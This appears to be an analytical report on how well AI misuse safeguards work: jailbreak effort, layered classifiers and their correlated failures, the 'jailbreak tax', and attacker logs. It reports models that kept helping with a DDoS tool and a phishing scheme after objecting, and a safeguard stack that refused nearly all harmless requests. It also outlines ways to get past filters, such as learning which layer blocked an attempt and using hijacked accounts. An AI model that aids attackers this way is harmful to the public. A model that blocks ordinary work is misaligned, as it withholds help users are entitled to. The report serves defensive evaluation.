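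None of the scenarios the investigators gave Claude involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so the May 2025 protections weren't meant to prevent them. Someone who had read that Anthropic was strengthening its defences against catastrophic misuse could easily have missed this. They might also not have known that Anthropic gives some users access to models without these classifiers. A block rate measured on ordinary accounts doesn't apply to those users.

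Clear reporting can correct both misunderstandings with little downside. When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, it published a detailed list of the harms that the model's cybersecurity classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent. A government official who reads such a list can see which routes to misuse are still open. Attackers can read it too, which helps them a little, but GAO's investigators found open routes within hours without such a list.

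### The dispute over ten hours

If an attacker needs help with only a few questions, the easiest way past the safeguards may be a jailbreak that works on just those questions. Participants in a forum discussion of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safeguards the company's models need, disagreed about how much this matters. Anthropic had replaced the policy's main commitments in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version at Anthropic, argued that the old one had pushed the company to make its models much harder to jailbreak in the areas of greatest concern.

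Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, didn't consider this a success. As he understood it, about ten hours of effort would jailbreak basically any model. Ten hours is a tiny part of the time it takes to make a biological weapon, so he thought it would barely inconvenience anyone serious about making one. He thought it at least 75% likely that jailbreaking would remain a moderate obstacle at most. He agreed that nobody had published an easy universal jailbreak, but thought it mattered more that anyone who tried moderately hard could apparently get an answer to one particular question.

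A commenter named Drake replied that Habryka's example was the wrong kind because it concerned a chemical weapon. A footnote to Anthropic's announcement had limited the relevant protections to biological weapons at the time. Drake expected that comparable help with a dangerous pathogen would be much harder to get, especially with the better classifiers of 2026, and asked for evidence to the contrary. But Drake shared some of Habryka's doubts about using universal jailbreaks as the measure of safeguards, at least for attackers who can do their own jailbreaking.

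One of the testers behind the chemical example then joined the discussion, confirmed that Drake was right about the footnote, and added that the team had later got past the biology filters too. This took about 40 hours and produced a method that could extract information in a range of settings. The team reported the vulnerability, and it was then fixed. Habryka accepted that he might be wrong and said he would think about it more. Another participant noted that someone who sends many requests in search of a jailbreak is easier for monitors to catch.

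The worked example on delay involves a 60-day project and 100 requests. With eight-hour days, having to spend ten hours finding a single jailbreak that then works on everything cuts the added risk by 4%, and having to spend 40 hours cuts it by 15%. On these assumptions, Habryka is right that ten hours barely matters, and under the tester's correction the safeguard reduces risk about four times as much but is still weak.

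His preference for looking at single questions leads to a different result, though. Suppose 20 of the 100 requests trigger the filter and each needs its own jailbreak, which takes ten hours to find. The attacker loses 25 days, and the added risk falls by 60%. The result therefore depends mostly on whether finding the first jailbreak makes the second quicker to find, and neither side offered evidence on this. Anthropic had said in its announcement that the protections did not aim to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal, and that it expected people to find new ones. The company had therefore disclosed the gap that Habryka identified, although readers of a headline about stronger protections may not have known about it.

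### Safeguards as permission to release

A safeguard can also do harm by persuading a company that a dangerous model is ready for the public. Some developers' policies deliberately tie the decision to release a model to its safeguards. Anthropic describes its original policy, from 2023, as a set of if-then commitments that required matching safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to help with dangerous weapons. The policy implies that once those safeguards are in place, the company may go ahead.

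Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) shows the policy in practice. Although its latest model didn't require the stricter protections, Anthropic built them because it expected that its next models might, and then released Claude Opus 4 under them. A supporter would say the policy worked, since the safeguards were ready before the model was. But they also let the company release a model it might otherwise have held back, and a critic would say the safety of that decision depends on whether the safeguards are as good as the company thinks.

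Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. An existing model adds 5 units of harm a year. Its successor would add 100 without safeguards, but tests suggest that a filter removes 97% of this, which leaves 3. The company replaces the old model with the new one and believes it has made the world slightly safer. If the filter really removes 60%, the new model adds 40 units, eight times as much as the old one. In general, with *e* for the share of added harm that the filter really removes, the release makes things worse whenever:

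(1 − e) × harm added by the new model unguarded > harm added by the old model

Here the filter would have to remove more than 95% for the release to be an improvement. A filter that removes 60% would be valuable on a model that was already public, but relying on it to justify releasing a model is dangerous.

Whether the filter is to blame for the extra harm depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have released the new model regardless, the filter has lowered the harm from 100 to 40. If the company would have kept the old model, the filter has raised it from 5 to 40. With these numbers, the filter does more harm than good only if there was less than a 37% chance that the company would have released the model unguarded. Companies rarely reveal what they would have done, which makes the claim hard to test. (A later section looks at whether safeguard ratings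 change decisions at all.)

The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires the company to make a strong argument that the risk is low, rather than meet a fixed list of requirements at each level of ability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that a company can always produce a safety case that convinces itself if the release matters enough to it, and that Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He also criticises the policy for having no checkpoint that a model must pass before release, and doubts that monitoring users is a good plan given how often people succeed in jailbreaking models. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, and the last revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A critic could take this as further evidence that the company can move its own limits, though the company says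 the new threshold tracks the danger better.

These objections are more about who judges the evidence than about the filters. In the invented example, if the company had tested its filter against adaptive attackers, found that it removed 60% of the harm, and been willing to act on that result, it would have held back the new model and kept working on the filter.

More reporting won't remove a company's strong incentive to overstate its safeguards when a poor result would block a profitable release. Anthropic's periodic risk reports don't block releases, and thezvi, who is otherwise very critical of the new policy, agrees that this makes them more likely to be candid and complete. But it may also make them easy to ignore. Outside testers could ease this conflict because they have less to lose from a bad result.

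### Sturdier measures

Nobody can make a biological weapon from text alone. The point.free blog post *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* argues that past groups that tried had enough information but failed at the biology. At its peak, Islamic State had hundreds of people working on chemical and biological weapons, with a budget of more than ten million dollars a year. It carried out dozens of chemical attacks but never had a usable biological weapon. Living material reacts to small changes in temperature, acidity and contamination, and is hard to handle outside a controlled laboratory.

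If this is right, controls on custom-made DNA, laboratory equipment and dangerous ingredients protect against attackers wherever they get their instructions, while a model's filter protects only against people who use that model. Suppose attackers who rely on guarded models cause 40% of expected harm, and people who use open-weight models or no AI cause the other 60%. Even a perfect filter could remove at most 40% of the harm. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers who rely on guarded models removes 36%, if they then give up, while a control on materials that stops half of all attackers removes 50%.

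The critics' conclusion doesn't follow from this comparison, because a society can have both the filter and the control. Expected harm is 32 units with both, 50 with the control alone, and 64 with the filter alone. On these figures, introducing the filter is a mistake only if there is more than a 56% chance that it prevents a control that would otherwise have gone ahead.

That seems high if the concern is money. AI companies pay for their own filters, and if they stopped, the savings wouldn't go to the agencies that regulate chemicals or DNA. Filters and regulation more plausibly compete for political attention. Mascaro reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests, plans hearings on AI in the new Congress. Those hearings could lead to better safeguards. But GAO said the information in the plans wasn't new, so for homemade bombs it might do as much good to ask how people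 obtain the ingredients. That question would seem less urgent if filters appeared to have dealt with the problem. This is the least well supported of the four claims because it rests on how politicians and companies might respond, not on a case where filters displaced anything.

The claim that information was never the main obstacle to a biological weapon is also hard to reconcile with the worry about releases. If the claim is true, releasing a model that leaks information adds little risk, even if its filter is weak. The critic can hold both views by arguing that newer models do more than supply facts, for instance by helping a novice work out why an experiment failed. But then the model helps with the work at which earlier groups failed, and a filter that blocks such help becomes more valuable.

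Hacking has no ingredients to control, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and a connection. The closest equivalent is repairing vulnerable software before anyone exploits it, which works against every attacker regardless of the AI model they use. Filters can conflict more directly with this measure, because a filter that refuses to discuss software flaws also hinders the people who repair them. A developer therefore has to count the flaws left unrepaired as a result among the filter's harms.

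## Whether several imperfect layers multiply their protection

People broadly agree that developers should layer their safeguards, but they disagree about how much protection the extra layers add. Advocates of layering often multiply the layers' miss rates, the share of attacks that each layer lets through. By that calculation, three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Critics answer that the layers miss many of the same attacks, so the second and third may add very little protection.

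Both sides can appeal to the Swiss cheese model, which comes from James Reason's work on accidents. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an attack succeeds only if it passes through a hole in every slice. Adding slices helps if the holes are in random places, because they seldom line up, but it doesn't help if every slice has its holes in the same places.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how often ten safety techniques would all fail together if each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together in one case in ten, which is a billion times as often and no better than using one technique alone. The paper covers techniques for making AI systems behave safely, not misuse filters, but the same arithmetic applies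 to both.

### What tests of single layers leave out

Most real stacks are probably somewhere between these extremes, and tests of single layers can't show where. For example, 8% of attacks might defeat every layer of a three-layer stack, perhaps because those requests look like ordinary chemistry homework, while each layer independently misses about 2.2% of the rest. Each layer would still miss 10% of attacks overall, so its test results would look the same as if the layers were independent. But the stack would let through about 8% of attacks, eighty times the 0.1% that multiplication gives. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely lower that rate. Someone who tries ten attacks at random gets at least one through 1% of the time if the layers are independent, and 57% of the time if they share this weakness.

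Multiplying the miss rates can also overstate how many attacks get through. If no attack defeats all three layers, together they stop every attack, even though each layer misses 10%. The joint miss rate of three such layers can therefore be anywhere from zero to 10%.

Researchers often measure the overlap between two layers with φ (phi), a correlation coefficient for yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 if the layers fail independently, 1 if they fail on exactly the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. For layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

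share that both miss = p₁p₂ + φ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the share that both miss depends on φ, the correlation between their misses. That share is 1% if φ is 0, 5.5% if φ is 0.5 and 10% if φ is 1. In the invented example, any two layers have a φ of 0.78.

Correlation distorts the estimate most when each layer misses few attacks. If two layers each miss half of all attacks, a correlation (φ) of 0.1 raises the share that both miss from 25% to 27.5%. If each misses only 1%, the same correlation raises the share that both miss from 0.01% to 0.11%, about eleven times as much.

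The value of a second layer therefore depends on which attacks it misses as well as how many. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of attacks. If the second misses only 5%, but the first misses all of those too, 5% of attacks get past both. If the second misses 40% but fails independently of the first, only 4% get past both. Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to research, and would often prioritize techniques that fail in unusual ways over more reliable ones that fail in the same ways as the rest.

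### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced this question decades ago. If several teams write the same program separately, an operator can run all the versions and use the majority answer, so a mistake does damage only if most versions share it. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested such programs and found that they failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent, even though the programmers had worked separately.

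*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) cites this result alongside Eckhardt and Lee's finding that separately developed programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. Safeguards can fail together for the same reason. If a tenth of attacks are hard to recognise, and each of three layers misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest, each layer's overall miss rate is again 10%. Even if the layers share no weakness and reach their decisions independently, together they let through 5.5% of attacks, 55 times the 0.1% that multiplication predicts.

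Two layers may miss the same attacks because they share a weakness or because those attacks are hard for every design to stop. If the layers share a weakness, the developer can replace one with a layer of a different design. If the attacks are hard for every design, a replacement helps less, and the developer may need a measure that doesn't depend on recognising the attack, such as a limit on who gets access.

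### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure the overlap directly. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak safety training, and used an automated search to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The search repeatedly revised each prompt to suit the safeguard it faced. They ran every search three times, and an AI grader judged the answers.

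| Safeguard | What it does | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusals | 75% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's internal activity at an early stage | 75% |
| Anomaly filter | Flags strange-looking text | 74% |
| Middle probe | Reads the model's internal activity about halfway through | 73% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks statistically improbable text | 72% |
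| Scrambling | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority | 65% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate AI model to classify prompts and answers | 3% |

Five of the seven made no measurable difference. Scrambling helped a little, and the guard model stopped nearly everything.

In the first version of the paper, from August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported a positive φ, from 0.30 to 0.75, for all 15 pairs they could measure. Multiplying the attack's success rates against the likelihood filter and the middle probe predicted that it would beat both on 45% of requests, but it beat both on 58%. These results looked like good evidence for the critics.

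The revised version added a control, which ran the same attack several times on the model with no safeguards and compared the runs with each other. The average φ was 0.62 between two such runs and 0.585 between two safeguards, excluding the guard model. On average, two safeguards therefore overlapped no more than two runs of the same attack on the model without safeguards. The pair of safeguards with the highest φ exceeded the control by 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 by which the control varied between pairs of runs.

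Much of the overlap arises because some requests are easy to get answered whatever the safeguard, while others rarely succeed. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request had succeeded on the unguarded model, the average φ fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, a model with stronger safety training, the same adjustment reduced it by only 34%.

The cause of the remaining correlation is unclear. All seven safeguards surround the same model, so a prompt that disrupts the model's tendency to refuse might also disrupt several safeguards at once. But the correlation could equally reflect differences in difficulty that the adjustment missed. The measure of difficulty is crude because, with three runs per request, it has only four possible values. The same AI grader also judged every answer, and its errors could make the safeguards look more alike than they are. To separate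 these explanations, researchers would have to vary the model while holding the safeguards fixed, which this experiment wasn't designed to do.

These comparisons tested each safeguard on prompts tailored to it, whereas in a real stack every layer faces the same attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also ran all seven safeguards on one set of 800 prompts. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a φ of 1 because neither blocked any prompts. A high φ can therefore mean that two safeguards share a weakness, or just that neither blocks anything.

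### Attacking the layers together

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked whole stacks. The table compares the results with three forecasts a developer could make from single-layer tests. The first is the product of the success rates in the previous table. The second is the number of requests on which the attack beat every layer when each was tested alone. The third is that the stack will be only as good as its best layer.

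| Stack | Multiplied | Beat every layer separately | Best layer alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both text filters | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 55% | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven layers | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

In every test, the combined layers protected far less than they would have if their protection multiplied. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger layer. Six layers together did somewhat better than the best of the six, but adding all six to the guard model made no detectable difference in 300 attempts.

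The unguarded model already withstood 26% of the attacks, so multiplying the attack success rates for all six safeguards counts that resistance six times. Multiplying only the reductions that each safeguard achieved gives a forecast of about 64% attack success for six layers, slightly worse than the measured 57%. This suggests that the stack was weak mainly because its individual layers were weak, rather than because their failures were correlated.

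The second forecast is also flawed. It predicts too few successful attacks, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between the layers, but randomness in the attack's search may explain much of the error. Each run against the model with no safeguards succeeds on 74% of requests, but by the φ formula, two runs would both succeed on only 67%. A forecast that requires the attack to succeed in two separate runs will therefore be too low even if the safeguards do nothing, and one that requires six successes will be lower still.

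The choice of attack mattered at least as much as the choice of layers. In a second experiment, an AI model rewrote its own prompts after reading the replies, with about a thirtieth as many tries per request. This attack was much weaker than the first against the unguarded model, succeeding 22% of the time, but it succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model, compared with 3% for the first. So the guard model removed about 96% of the first attack's successes and perhaps an eighth of the second's. The real reduction for the second attack may be larger, because its attempts against the guard model started from the results of the attack on the unguarded one. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have relied on a layer that did little to stop the second.

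The stack also blocked harmless requests. The model alone refused 8 of 100. When the seven safeguards ran separately, 60 of the requests drew a refusal from at least one of them, but the full stack refused 83. On another set of 400 harmless requests, it refused all but two. Its 2.3% miss rate therefore comes with so many refusals that hardly anyone could use the product.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only single-message attacks on Vicuna and Llama-2, which are small, old models, so their percentages are weak evidence of how well the layered safeguards at Anthropic or OpenAI work today. But the problems they found in the forecasts don't depend on the size of the model.

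### Hand-written rules and AI judges

Layers with less in common might fail more independently. Yang compared a set of 174 hand-written rules, which match patterns in text, with four AI judges. These layers decide whether to block an AI agent's next action, such as deleting a database. The test set included 560 actions that the layers were supposed to block.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Multiplied | Measured |
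|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Multiplication worked for the first pair and failed badly for the second. Across all the pairs, the median correlation (φ) was close to zero when rules were paired with a judge and 0.34 when two judges were paired.

Yang also expresses each result as the number of independent layers that would do equally well:

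equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(average miss rate)

The average here is the geometric mean. The three layers in the invented example, which together let through 8%, are worth 1.1 layers. Rules combined with a judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1 layers, while two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6. Using a second judge from another company didn't clearly help. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, pairing it with each of the others was worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

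Improving one layer may not improve the stack at all. Adding a pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but stacks that combined the rules with three judges let through exactly the same actions as before, because the judges were already catching what the new rules caught.

These results favour mixing different kinds of layer, but they don't prove that rules and judges are independent. The first pair jointly missed only seven actions, too few for Yang's formal test to establish independence. On a set of risky commands from another research team, pairs of rules and judges were about midway between independence and complete overlap. An independent layer can also be weak. In one group of actions, mostly on subjects the rules didn't cover, the rules missed 53%.

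Nobody in Yang's test was trying to get past the layers, which is a larger limitation for misuse. Someone who learns what the rules match can word an action to avoid them. If the judge still catches reworded actions at the same rate, the pair's miss rate rises from 1.3% to the judge's own 10.5%.

### A formula in place of a test

Developers who lack joint tests can try to adjust the multiplied figure by hand. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, does this for a proposed seven-layer defence for government chatbots. Four of the layers face an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation. Drawing on published research, Patil estimates that they miss 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of such attacks, which multiply to 0.045%. Patil accepts that some of these layers would fail together and therefore blends the product with the miss rate of the worst layer:

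joint miss rate = (product)^(1 − ρ) × (worst layer's miss rate)^ρ

The correlation factor ρ (rho) ranges from 0 for independent layers to 1 for completely correlated layers. The published results don't follow from the formula. The table compares them with the correct values and with the results of a version of the formula that uses the best layer instead of the worst.

| ρ | Published | Formula, worked correctly | With the best layer instead |
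|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.47% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | | 30% | 5% |

The published miss rate of 8.2% for the four-layer stack is impossible. The last layer is human review, which Patil estimates misses 5% of attacks. Every successful attack has to get past the reviewers, so the whole stack can't miss more than 5%. The formula itself gives a miss rate above 5% once ρ exceeds about 0.72, because it uses the wrong layer, and using the best layer corrects this.

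The correction doesn't help anyone choose ρ, and that choice can move the answer from 0.045% to 5%. Patil calls ρ an estimate and says that measuring how the layers fail together is essential. But a measured φ can't simply replace ρ. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 5.5% of attacks get past both when φ is 0.5, compared with 3.2% when ρ is 0.5.

A developer can calculate ρ from a joint test. Yang's results imply a ρ of about 0.7 for the two judges and about zero for the rules and a judge, so a developer who assumed one typical value would be wrong about at least one pair. But anyone who has run the joint test already knows the joint miss rate and no longer needs the formula.

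Patil argues that layers borrowed from different fields, such as network security and aviation safety, should have little in common. A simulation of four of the seven layers gives this argument only limited support. On 416 harmful requests from a public benchmark, the layer that analyses meaning flagged 70.9% by itself, and all four together flagged 71.2%. The simulated stack flagged all 40 gradual attacks in another test, but Patil wrote both the attacks and the defence.

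### What a joint test has to include

To measure how much a stack of safeguards stops, testers have to attack it with every layer running in its final order and at its final settings. They also have to design attacks against the whole stack, because replaying prompts that beat one layer mostly tests whether the other layers stop prompts that weren't designed to beat them.

Layered safeguards can protect much less if a refusal reveals which layer stopped the attacker. If three independent layers each let through one try in ten, an attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped him, and can solve that layer without undoing his progress on the others, needs about 30. The tries needed for each layer then add instead of multiplying, even though the layers are independent. As an example of this kind of weakness, Alotaibi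 and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a series of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. A test will overstate the protection if it hides from testers which layer stopped them when real users could find out.

A weak attack can make a stack look perfect. In the August version of their paper, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six layers without the guard model and failed on all 100 requests. After they changed the filters' settings and the search, 57% of attempts succeeded. Testers therefore need more than one kind of attack and should report the effort each took. They should also test harmless requests and repeat the test with one layer removed at a time.

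Testers also have to decide in advance what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of the actions if passing a case to a human counts as catching it, and 9.8% if it doesn't. The 1.4% figure is right only if someone is there to review the case.

Very low miss rates take a lot of testing to confirm. On Llama-2, the full seven-layer stack withstood all 300 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate against that attack was below about 1%. To support the 0.1% predicted by multiplying the miss rates of three layers, they would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes.

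## What attackers do when a safeguard stops them

When an AI model refuses a request, the attacker can spend the time or money to get past the safeguard, switch to another model, or give up. How much the refusal lowers the risk depends on how many attackers take each option.

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of success with unrestricted use of the best model. If he gets past its safeguards, he has an 18% chance, because the answers are slightly worse. He has a 15% chance with an open-weight model and no chance if he gives up. The table shows what a filter that initially stops everybody would achieve against three populations of attackers.

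| Get past the filter | Switch models | Give up | Average chance of success | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 16.7% | 17% |
| 20% | 65% | 15% | 13.4% | 33% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 6.6% | 67% |

The filter is the same in every row. Researchers have measured quantities related to the 18% and the 15%, since these depend largely on the AI models. There is much less evidence on the shares, which depend on what people choose to do.

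### What a bypass does to the answers

Getting past a safeguard takes time, which is what Clymer and colleagues' model counts, but it can also make the answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and defined it as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

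The jailbreak tax is the share of its accuracy that a model loses after a jailbreak. It excludes questions that the model still refused, so it measures how good the answers are, not how often the jailbreak works. A model that normally gets 90% of questions right, but only 45% after a jailbreak, has a tax of 50%.

Only an expert can grade real answers about weapons, and even an expert may not know how much better the model would have done without safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by making models refuse questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained some models to treat maths or biology as forbidden, and for another model they reworded maths problems to sound dangerous. They tried eight jailbreaks on three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

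In the April 2025 results, some jailbreaks barely affected the model's performance. Others got the model to answer but made its reasoning much worse, and the worst cut accuracy on school maths problems by 91% in one comparison. Someone who couldn't check the answers might not have noticed. This loss of accuracy looked like a second defence that developers got without extra work, although an attacker who happened to choose one of the better jailbreaks avoided it.

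A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the exercise at Anthropic with newer models. Most of their 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, some through the company's bounty programme. The researchers applied the jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions covering biological knowledge and reasoning. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might.

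When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% with its reasoning set to the maximum. On four of the five sets of questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within a few percentage points of Opus 4.5 with no jailbreak. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 about three months before Opus 4.6, so on most of these tests the average jailbreak set an attacker back by roughly three months of AI progress.

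An average over 28 jailbreaks doesn't quite reflect what an attacker faces, though, because most of them hardly ever get past Anthropic's current filter. Zhu and colleagues checked this with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models the filter protects.

| Jailbreak | How often it gets past the filter | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest, found by automated search | 92–100% | Under 5% |
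| The runner-up | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Some of the more complicated ones | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Close to 0% | Varies |

Most jailbreaks still make a model's answers noticeably worse, but the strongest one barely affects them. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether versions of the strongest attack that fooled the filter more thoroughly damaged the answers more, and found no such trade-off. They recommend that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less useful. Anthropic's February risk report had still mentioned this degradation in its discussion of biological weapons. The company's own researchers had little to gain by arguing against it, which makes their result easier to believe.

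Even a small loss of accuracy can matter in a long project. If an attacker needs ten correct answers in a row and can't tell when one is wrong, a 7.7% loss on each answer leaves him with 45% of his original chance of getting all ten right. A 2% loss, which is how much the strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy, leaves him with 82%. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the question set that demanded the most reasoning and by 12% on the set that demanded the least. In a preliminary test where the model had to act as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%.

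The tax probably hinders hackers least, because they can run a piece of code, see that it fails and ask again. Someone growing a pathogen may wait weeks to discover a mistake. The multiple-choice tests don't measure this difference, so the finding that the tax has nearly disappeared is better supported for knowledge than for whole projects.

### Novices and working criminals

Zhu and colleagues tested models with scripts rather than people, who can get frustrated or lose interest. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They gave everyone internet access and some participants several AI models as well, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. After statistical adjustment, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

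Of the participants who had AI, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble with its safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues conclude that the safeguards of the time barely reduced dangerous use. If they are right, most novices belong in the first column of the opening table or never encounter a filter.

The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to the abstract, participants reported little difficulty, but the researchers used AI to search written responses for mentions of difficulty, so anyone who didn't bring it up could count as having had none. The tasks were also test questions about biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses, and developers may have meant their models to answer many of them. Participants used models from mid-2025, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under its stricter protections against biological weapons. The study is good evidence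 that novices who could switch freely between the models of 2025 seldom got stuck on such questions, but it doesn't show what a novice would do today after a filter blocked an openly dangerous request.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, published an analysis of logs and other files from attackers' AI tools. These files are the closest thing to a record of what attackers do when a safeguard stops them. The attackers had exposed the files online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The attackers mostly used closed models to write malicious software, look for software flaws and run scams.

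Talos found that the models' safeguards gave little protection. Most of the attackers got the help they wanted without any sophisticated technique, and this held across models and companies. When a safeguard did react, it usually achieved little. One man who knew little about programming got a model to build a tool that knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The model began to object only after it had delivered the basic tool. He kept arguing and the model kept objecting, but by then he seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs. In another case, a model told the operator of a mass-mailing scheme that his plan was close to phishing, but later dropped the objection and went on working.

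The late refusals had some value, since the man with the TVs needed constant effort to get his tool repaired and may never have made money from it. But Talos's examples suggest that the timing of a refusal matters as much as its firmness. If a project needs 20 pieces of help, refusing the nineteenth hinders the attacker much less than refusing the second.

These logs can't show what share of attackers get past safeguards. Talos collected them from machines running products such as Claude Code and Gemini, so people who had already moved to other models were less likely to appear. Anyone who gave up after one refusal would have left a short log, or perhaps nothing that identified them as a criminal. The sample also leaves out attackers careful enough not to expose their files. The logs do show that many active criminals, some of them unskilled, found the best-guarded products usable enough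 to stay with.

Talos found signs that some attackers instead used compromised business accounts and access keys. This gets round identity checks, and when the developer bans the account, the ban falls on the victim. It may also give attackers access to capabilities that the developer reserves for trusted customers. Tests of how long a jailbreak takes leave out the effort of obtaining accounts unless the testers also measure it, as Clymer and colleagues do for new accounts.

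### How far behind the alternatives are

Talos watched one attacker drop a model that refused his request and switch to an uncensored one, which complied. How much capability an attacker loses by switching depends mainly on how far the best freely available models lag behind the best guarded ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched a given open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

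For hacking, the gap is longer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, depending on the kind of test. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months.

| Source | Ability | Leading open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
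| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

Public test scores may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, which would make their models look more capable than an attacker would find them.

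It is hard to say whether the gap in hacking is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so its July figure was an improvement for the open models. But the closed models in that comparison came out before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, which made the best closed models harder to match. In a later evaluation reported by NIST, the US standards institute, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

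An attacker who accepts the lag faces few other obstacles. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in May 2026 and found that its safeguards failed 98–100% of the time. AISI's testers met only occasional refusals from the same model and easily got past them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that SaferAI set it, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the evaluation that NIST reported. So for the second column of the opening table, getting past the safeguards takes almost no effort, and almost all of the loss comes from using a weaker model.

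Switching to another model can even save money. At list prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but a criminal who attacks thousands of small companies might prefer 70 attempts with it to one with Claude. The weaker models can also do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

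### What a few months are worth

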